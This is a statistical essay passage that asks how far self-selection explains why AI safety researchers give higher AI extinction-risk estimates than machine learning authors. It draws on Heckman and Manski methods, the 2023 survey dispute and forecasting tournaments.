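A funding lottery among qualified applicants would be a promising source of random variation in who enters the field. Suppose 80% of winners and 30% of losers enter. The losers who enter must have been unusually determined. If applicants' average risk estimate is 20% and the selection correlation among them is 0.5, the average is 37% among losers who enter and 25% among winners who enter. Heckman's method can use this difference to recover the average for all applicants.

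But admission might change people's beliefs. If a year in the programme added 0.61 to the winners' log-odds, they would also average 37%. The method would then detect no selection and estimate the applicants' average at 37%. The programme could avoid this by asking for estimates before the draw. It would then have every applicant's answer and would only need to correct for who applied.

A narrow admission cut-off works much like a lottery for applicants just above and just below it. As with a lottery, some of those who miss out will get in the following year or find another route, which weakens the cut-off's effect on entry. If the score partly reflects applicants' views about risk, people on either side are comparable only very close to the cut-off.

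Distance from a hub, meaning a city with many AI safety organisations, affects how much a person must give up to join. Suppose 10% of people near a hub join and 1% of people far away do, with a selection correlation of 0.5 in both groups. The average estimate of AI risk would be 16% among nearby members and 28% among distant ones, even though the two populations had the same beliefs. An analyst comparing only members might wrongly conclude that living far away makes people worry about AI. Heckman describes the same error in studies of women's pay, where having children can appear to lower wages only because it affects which women work.

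Worried people may also move to a hub, and others may become worried after hearing the arguments there. Using the place where someone studied as an undergraduate would reduce the problem of worried people moving, but beliefs also differ between regions. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. According to AI Impacts, those who had studied in Asia also gave higher median estimates of extinction risk. Distance from a hub would therefore be more credible when comparing people within one region.

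### The dispute over the 2023 survey

The 2023 survey went to 18,459 working email addresses. To check for bias, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, which may have made the results slightly less alarming. These checks compare traits and don't apply a Heckman-type correction, so they could miss differences of opinion between researchers with similar careers.

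Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect an AI catastrophe. Some asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could be used to support alarming conclusions.

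Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond either, but only because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. So the machine learning survey, like the Norwegian one, had more than one kind of non-respondent, and a single correction could easily be wrong for one of them. Disapproval also doesn't always keep people from answering. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it.

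Grace replies to such concerns in the AI Impacts FAQ. The invitation didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have used that to decide whether to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If the extinction questions were driving sceptics away, more people should have left partway through.

Grace also calculates how much the dropouts could have skewed the medians. Suppose the 5% who left early were exactly the least worried people, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the later extinction question. The true medians for the two sets of extinction questions would then be at about the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, and the answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

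This is a strong reply about people who dropped out partway, but another 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. Dietterich's objection seems more relevant to this group. In the question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, 58% of 2,704 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If everyone else who opened the survey would have given a lower figure, the share would be 0.58 × 2,704/3,270, or about 48%, and the median would fall just below 5%. (This was calculated for this reference.)

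That worst case is unlikely because people who left without answering could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. A little evidence suggests that some people stay away because of their views. In 2024 the team invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part, and two of the twelve who replied said they feared the consequences of such research. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of people are too few to show how common this is.

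### Bounds instead of a corrected figure

About 15,000 of the people contacted never opened the survey, and Grace's calculation doesn't cover them. The economist Charles Manski developed a way to find out what a survey implies if nothing is assumed about the people who didn't answer. The formula in Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, amounts to

lowest possible share = response rate × share among respondents,

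highest possible share = lowest possible share + non-response rate.

If 15% of people respond and half of the respondents answer above 5%, the share of the whole population above 5% is at least 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5% and at most 7.5% + 85% = 92.5%. Surveying more people doesn't narrow this range unless a larger fraction respond.

Other summaries are no more informative. The mean of 16.2% on the general extinction question would be compatible with a population mean anywhere from 2.4% to 87.4%. The population median could be anything from 0% to 100%, because non-respondents outnumber respondents. The population mean in log-odds has no bounds, because the method in Manski's *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989) requires answers to have a minimum and a maximum, and log-odds have neither.

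A wide range that contains the true value can be better than a precise estimate that is wrong. In the Norwegian survey, Dutz and colleagues calculated bounds of 30% to 83% for employment before the lockdown. That range is too wide for most purposes, but it contains the true figure of 57%. The Heckman model's estimate was 83%, the top of the range.

Extra assumptions can narrow the bounds, although Manski warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. For the true share to be as low as 7.5%, everyone who puts the risk above 5% must have answered the survey, while only 8% of everyone else did. This is hard to believe, because the invitation didn't mention risk.

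It may be more realistic to assume that people on one side of 5% were at most twice as likely to answer as people on the other. If those above 5% were twice as likely to answer, each of them would represent half as many people, and the true share above 5% would be 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 33%. If those below 5% were twice as likely, the share would be 67%. A threefold difference would give a range of 25% to 75%. (These ranges were also calculated for this reference.) Even then, at least a quarter of machine learning authors would put the risk above 5%, but it would be unclear whether most do.

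A sceptic might assume only that non-respondents are no more worried than respondents, which gives a range of 7.5% to 50%. But when Dutz and colleagues tried similar one-sided assumptions, in the direction their payment experiment suggested, the resulting ranges missed the truth for all six outcomes.

Bounds are even less informative about entry. If the field is 5% of the population and every member answers a survey, the other 95% is still unobserved. Even if every member put the risk above 5%, the share of the whole population that would do the same could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

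## Whether selection alone explains the gap

The career model can estimate how much of the gap selection explains, unlike bounds that assume almost nothing about people outside the field. It can do this because it assumes much more, and the two surveys contain enough detail to test some of those assumptions.

### Fitting the medians and the spread

If the machine learning authors' opinions follow a bell curve in log-odds, their median and mean together imply a standard deviation of about 2.4. The Summit attendees' median is 1.85 log-odds higher than theirs. Setting the career model's selection shift, r × σ × λ, equal to that gap gives

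r = 1.85 / (2.4 × λ).

The inverse Mills ratio, λ, depends on the share of the population that enters the field. In a 2025 count, the field had about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in other work, such as policy. To build their mailing list, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from one year's papers at six venues. The 600 technical staff would be 2.8% of that number, or 3.3% after another year of growth at 21%. All 1,100 staff would be 5%. But many people who could have entered AI safety didn't publish at those venues that year. If the pool of potential entrants is three times as large, the technical staff are about 1% of it.

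The table, calculated for this reference, covers that range. Its last two columns start from the spread of opinion instead of the median. The middle half of the Summit answers ran from 14% to 50%, a width of 1.82 in log-odds. The middle half of a bell curve spans 1.35 standard deviations, so the attendees' standard deviation is 1.82/1.35 ≈ 1.35 in log-odds.

| Share entering | λ | Correlation that fits the medians | Standard deviation it predicts inside the field | Correlation that fits a standard deviation of 1.35 | Field's average it predicts |
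|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.29 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 93% |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.34 | 2.28 | 0.88 | 87% |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.37 | 2.25 | 0.89 | 81% |

Selection alone can easily explain the difference in medians, because a weak preference is enough to produce it. If 3% of people enter, a correlation of 0.34 between belief and inclination to join moves the median from 5% to 25%. Belief then accounts for about a ninth of the variation in that inclination. Someone who puts the risk at 50% would have a 6% chance of entering, compared with 2.3% for someone at 5%.

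The spread of opinion is much harder to explain than the average, because no single correlation accounts for both. Selection this weak removes almost none of the population's disagreement, so the field should be far more divided than the attendees were. Selection strong enough to narrow the spread to 1.35 would put the field's average above 80%.

The 1.85 is uncertain, because two polls of AI safety and strategy researchers from around 2021 gave different medians. The first had 44 respondents and medians of 20% and 30% on its two questions, while the second had 75 respondents and a median of 10%. A MIRI employee ran the first poll, and MIRI staff made up 19% of its respondents who named an employer, compared with 2% in the second. The MIRI staff's average answer to the question with the 30% median was about 80%. Both polls also defined catastrophe more broadly than the 2023 survey did. If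 3% enter the field, a field median of 10% would require a correlation of 0.14, and a median of 30% would require 0.39. The fitted correlation could therefore easily be off by half, but even 0.39 is far below the 0.88 needed to explain the spread.

### The missing low answers

Most of the misfit is at the bottom of the scale. With 3% entering and a correlation of 0.34, the model predicts that about 21% of the field would put the risk below 5%. That would be 12 of the 59 attendees, but none gave an answer that low in the poll. The model fits better at the top, where it predicts that 20% of attendees would answer 70% or more, and 15% did.

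A strict threshold produces this kind of one-sided gap. It didn't fit the attendees' answers in the illustrative population, whose standard deviation is 1.5, but it fits them very well if the standard deviation is 2.4. The threshold then has to be about 7% to give a field median of 25%, and 44% of the population exceeds it.

AI safety hasn't recruited 44% of machine learning researchers. But belief could act as a minimum threshold for entry, rather than the most worried people joining first. People who put the risk below 7% would not consider the career, and among those above 7%, entry would depend on pay, talent and luck, not on their exact estimate. If 3% of the population joined, that would be about one in 15 of those above the threshold. Because entry above the threshold is unrelated to belief, members' estimates would have the same distribution as if everyone above it had joined. The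 comparison below was calculated for this reference, partly by numerical integration.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean | Below 5% | 70% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | 14% | 25% | 50% | 34% | none | 15% |
| Career model, 3% entering, r = 0.34 | 7% | 25% | 61% | 35% | 21% | 20% |
| Gate at 7% | 13% | 25% | 50% | 34% | none | 13% |

Only the gate's position was fitted to the Summit poll, using the median. The other figures in the last row follow from the 2023 survey and the bell curve. The model has one small visible failure, a Summit answer of 5%, which falls just under the gate.

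A cruder version of this calculation doesn't need the bell curve. In the 2023 survey, 47% of authors answered at least 10%, and at most 3% answered between 5% and 10%. The authors below 10% therefore contributed between 0 and 2.8 percentage points to the overall mean of 16.2%. This puts the mean among authors who answered 10% or more between (16.2 − 2.8)/0.47 and 16.2/0.47, or 29% and 34%. The attendees' mean was 34.1%. Leaving out every author who answered below 10% thus closes most or all of the gap between the two means, even if no one's estimate changes. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so anyone could repeat the comparison with the full set of answers.

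The gate is also consistent with another result in the 2023 survey. Of the respondents asked, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and 54% called the problem of advanced AI doing what people ask for instead of what they want very important or among the most important in the field. Yet they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. Many researchers evidently take the danger seriously but work on something else.

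A close fit doesn't prove that people chose their careers this way. The same distribution would appear if sceptics joined the field and later changed their minds or left. It would also appear if the selection happened in who attended the Summit, because few people who put the risk at 1% would go, or be invited, to a conference on existential security. In that case we could learn little from the poll about the rest of the field. The invitations are probably part of the explanation, though nobody has published the estimates of safety researchers who weren't invited.

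### Other reasons for the narrow spread

Perhaps the machine learning authors' considered opinions vary less than their answers. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes and covered dozens of topics, so respondents can't have spent long on the extinction question. About 200 of the 2,750 or so respondents who forecast AI milestones gave lower probabilities for later years, which is inconsistent because a milestone only has to become feasible once. Some people also answer 50% when they mean they have no idea. If about 15% of the authors did so, and the rest resembled the illustrative population with its mean of 10%, the overall mean would be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 10 = 16%, close to the actual figure.

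If the true standard deviation is 1.5, the career model passes the test it failed above. With 1% entering and a correlation of 0.46, it gives the field a median of 25% and a standard deviation of 1.35, both matching the observed values. It still predicts that about five of the 59 attendees would answer below 5%, so the gate model fits better, but the mismatch is no longer large. However, careless answers would have to account for about 60% of the variance among the authors, which seems high. Asking the same authors twice would show whether they do, since careless answers shouldn't repeat.

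The Summit question's wording could account for some of the missing low answers, because counting dangers other than AI raises low answers much more than high ones in log-odds. Suppose every attendee added 3 percentage points for nuclear war, pandemics and the rest. Someone who put AI at 2% would then answer 5%, while someone at 48% would answer about 50%. Removing this addition lowers the attendees' median to 23% and raises their standard deviation from 1.35 to 1.48, still well short of 2.28.

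The difference in dates looks less important in light of later forecasts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, three months after the Summit poll, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI scientists, economists, company staff and other experts how likely AI was to cause a mass-death catastrophe. The median forecasts were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The question excluded bloodless disempowerment but included disasters far short of extinction. If three years of progress had moved expert opinion generally from 5% to 25%, this panel should have given higher numbers.

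Chance can't explain much either. A standard deviation estimated from the middle half of 59 answers has a sampling error of about 15%, so a true value of 2.28 would give an estimate as low as 1.35 well under 1% of the time.

Discussion is harder to rule out. If each member of a field with a standard deviation of 2.28 moved about two-fifths of the way to the field's average, the spread would fall to 1.35 and the average wouldn't change. Colleagues who meet constantly could plausibly influence each other that much. Learning could also narrow the spread if everyone in the field absorbed the same evidence, but it would have to raise the average at the same time. If it added 1.85 to everyone's log-odds without narrowing the spread, the middle half of the field would run from 6% to 63%.

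### The case that the field is mainly selected

If knowing more about AI risk led people to give high estimates, then better-informed people should be more worried, and sceptics should become more worried as they learn about it. Several studies have tested one or the other of these predictions, and on the whole they found less evidence for them than the learning explanation needs.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found no significant correlation between how much attendees at the Harvard event had previously heard about AI risk and their estimates beforehand. Those who had heard a little were about as worried as self-described experts. The audience's estimate started 1.66 log-odds above the mean of the machine learning authors, and the event added only 0.26, raising it from 50.5% to 56.9%. Whatever led these people to attend therefore mattered about six times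 as much as an hour of argument, although the event's question also assumed that nobody would restrain AI companies, which probably raised the answers. The effect of the argument shrank with experience, from 12 percentage points among people who had heard a little to 3 among those who had heard a great deal, so it would be wrong to estimate the total effect on a safety researcher by multiplying the effect of this event by the number of talks they have attended.

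Selection could have affected the first of these findings by hiding a real link between knowledge and concern in the wider population. A person who knows little about AI risk has no reason to attend such an event unless they are already worried, whereas a knowledgeable person might come out of interest.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a comparison between people with different expertise. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts from June to October 2022. As Grace and colleagues summarise the results, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was

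- 0.38% among superforecasters,
- 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risk,
- 3% among AI experts, and
- 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general.

The AI experts were 2.09 log-odds above the superforecasters, slightly more than the gap between the two surveys. But specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics, who have no special knowledge of AI, were 1.68 above the superforecasters, so about 80% of the difference appears between two groups who are not AI specialists. Like the AI experts, the nuclear and biological experts chose to work on catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. A general readiness to expect disaster would produce this pattern, and knowledge of machine learning doesn't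 explain it.

The experts may still have learned from one another. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a standard topic, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Even a virologist in the group may therefore have already heard the case for AI risk from friends. The expert groups were also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49% to 10%.

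The tournament paid people for persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were seeking confirmation of what they already believed. They also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how worried the other participants were. People who work in a self-selected field could easily make that mistake by treating their colleagues as typical.

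The tournament had weaknesses as a test of learning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Former participants describe slow comment threads, hasty notes and team members who never joined the discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its follow-up, the eight-week debate between worried participants and sceptics in 2023, partly to find out whether poor engagement explained the continued disagreement. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Even so, the sceptics' median forecast moved only about 3% of the distance to the worried group's, measured in log-odds.

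Both sides thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Their disagreement came from views that predated the project. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. These starting points sound like the kind of lasting differences between people that selection acts on. But the organisers had recruited people who disagreed strongly, so anyone the arguments could easily persuade had probably left the sceptical side beforehand.

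### The case that the field is better informed

Selection probably produced most of the gap. A model in which attendance depends on belief about the risk reproduces nearly the whole distribution of the attendees' answers, while the studies of persuasion found small effects. But selection can favor people who are right, and the basic model may be wrong to assume that everyone judges the risk equally well.

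The 2023 survey gives some support to this view. The difference between authors who had thought a lot about the subject (a median of 9%) and those who had thought little (5%) is 0.63 in log-odds, or about a third of the gap between the surveys. If all of it came from thinking, selection would have to supply only the other 1.21, and with 3% entering the correlation would fall from 0.34 to 0.22. Safety researchers have presumably thought about it far more than these authors, so the effect of learning could be larger still. It could also be zero, if worry is what made the authors think. (Another table in the paper shows a much stronger link, with 71% of the more thoughtful authors giving more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. It can't be reconciled with the median of 5% that the paper reports for the same kind of group on the same question, so it is safer to ignore it.)

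General experience of machine learning isn't associated with greater concern in the same way. Among all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 51% of those with ten years in their field and 48% of those with twenty. A defender of the safety field can reasonably reply that building AI systems and working out what they might eventually do are different skills, but must then claim that the field has expertise in a subject where nobody can yet check the answers.

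The closest available check uses forecasts of AI progress. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four AI benchmarks, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. The experts' forecasts were too low, though less so than everyone else's, whereas they should have been too high if self-selection had simply filled the group with people who exaggerate AI.

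The experts' better forecasts on AI are less impressive given their record on climate technology, where they also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did but were further from the truth. For 2024, they forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million. One explanation for both results is that specialists tend to expect fast progress in the technology they study, and AI happened to progress quickly. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen, so they were a poor test of who understands AI.

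Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how fast people expect AI to progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a median forecast of 1% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 in the slow scenario, where AI is a capable assistant, and 5% in the rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. For 2100, the panel's forecast rises by 1.69 log-odds between the two scenarios, nearly as much as the whole gap between the two surveys. So two groups could agree on the risk in each scenario and still differ by almost that much because one expects rapid progress and the other doesn't.

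The Summit attendees expected faster progress. Their median date for AI that can do more than 90% of jobs was 2033, whereas the 2023 authors' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The definitions differ, and the 2023 authors answered more than two years earlier. Among the attendees, shorter timelines were only weakly associated with higher risk estimates (a correlation of −0.25), so timelines are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But to the extent that they do, the field's high average reflects a belief that has so far matched events better than the expectation of slower progress.

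The panel also suggests that neither group is clearly closer to the target value. In log-odds, the authors' 5% and the attendees' 25% are equally far from about 12%, so the attendees are closer only if the target value is above that. The panel's members were not chosen for being worried about AI, and their median in the rapid scenario was 10%. The comparison is loose because they were asked about mass death. A modest error shared by the whole panel could change which group is closer.
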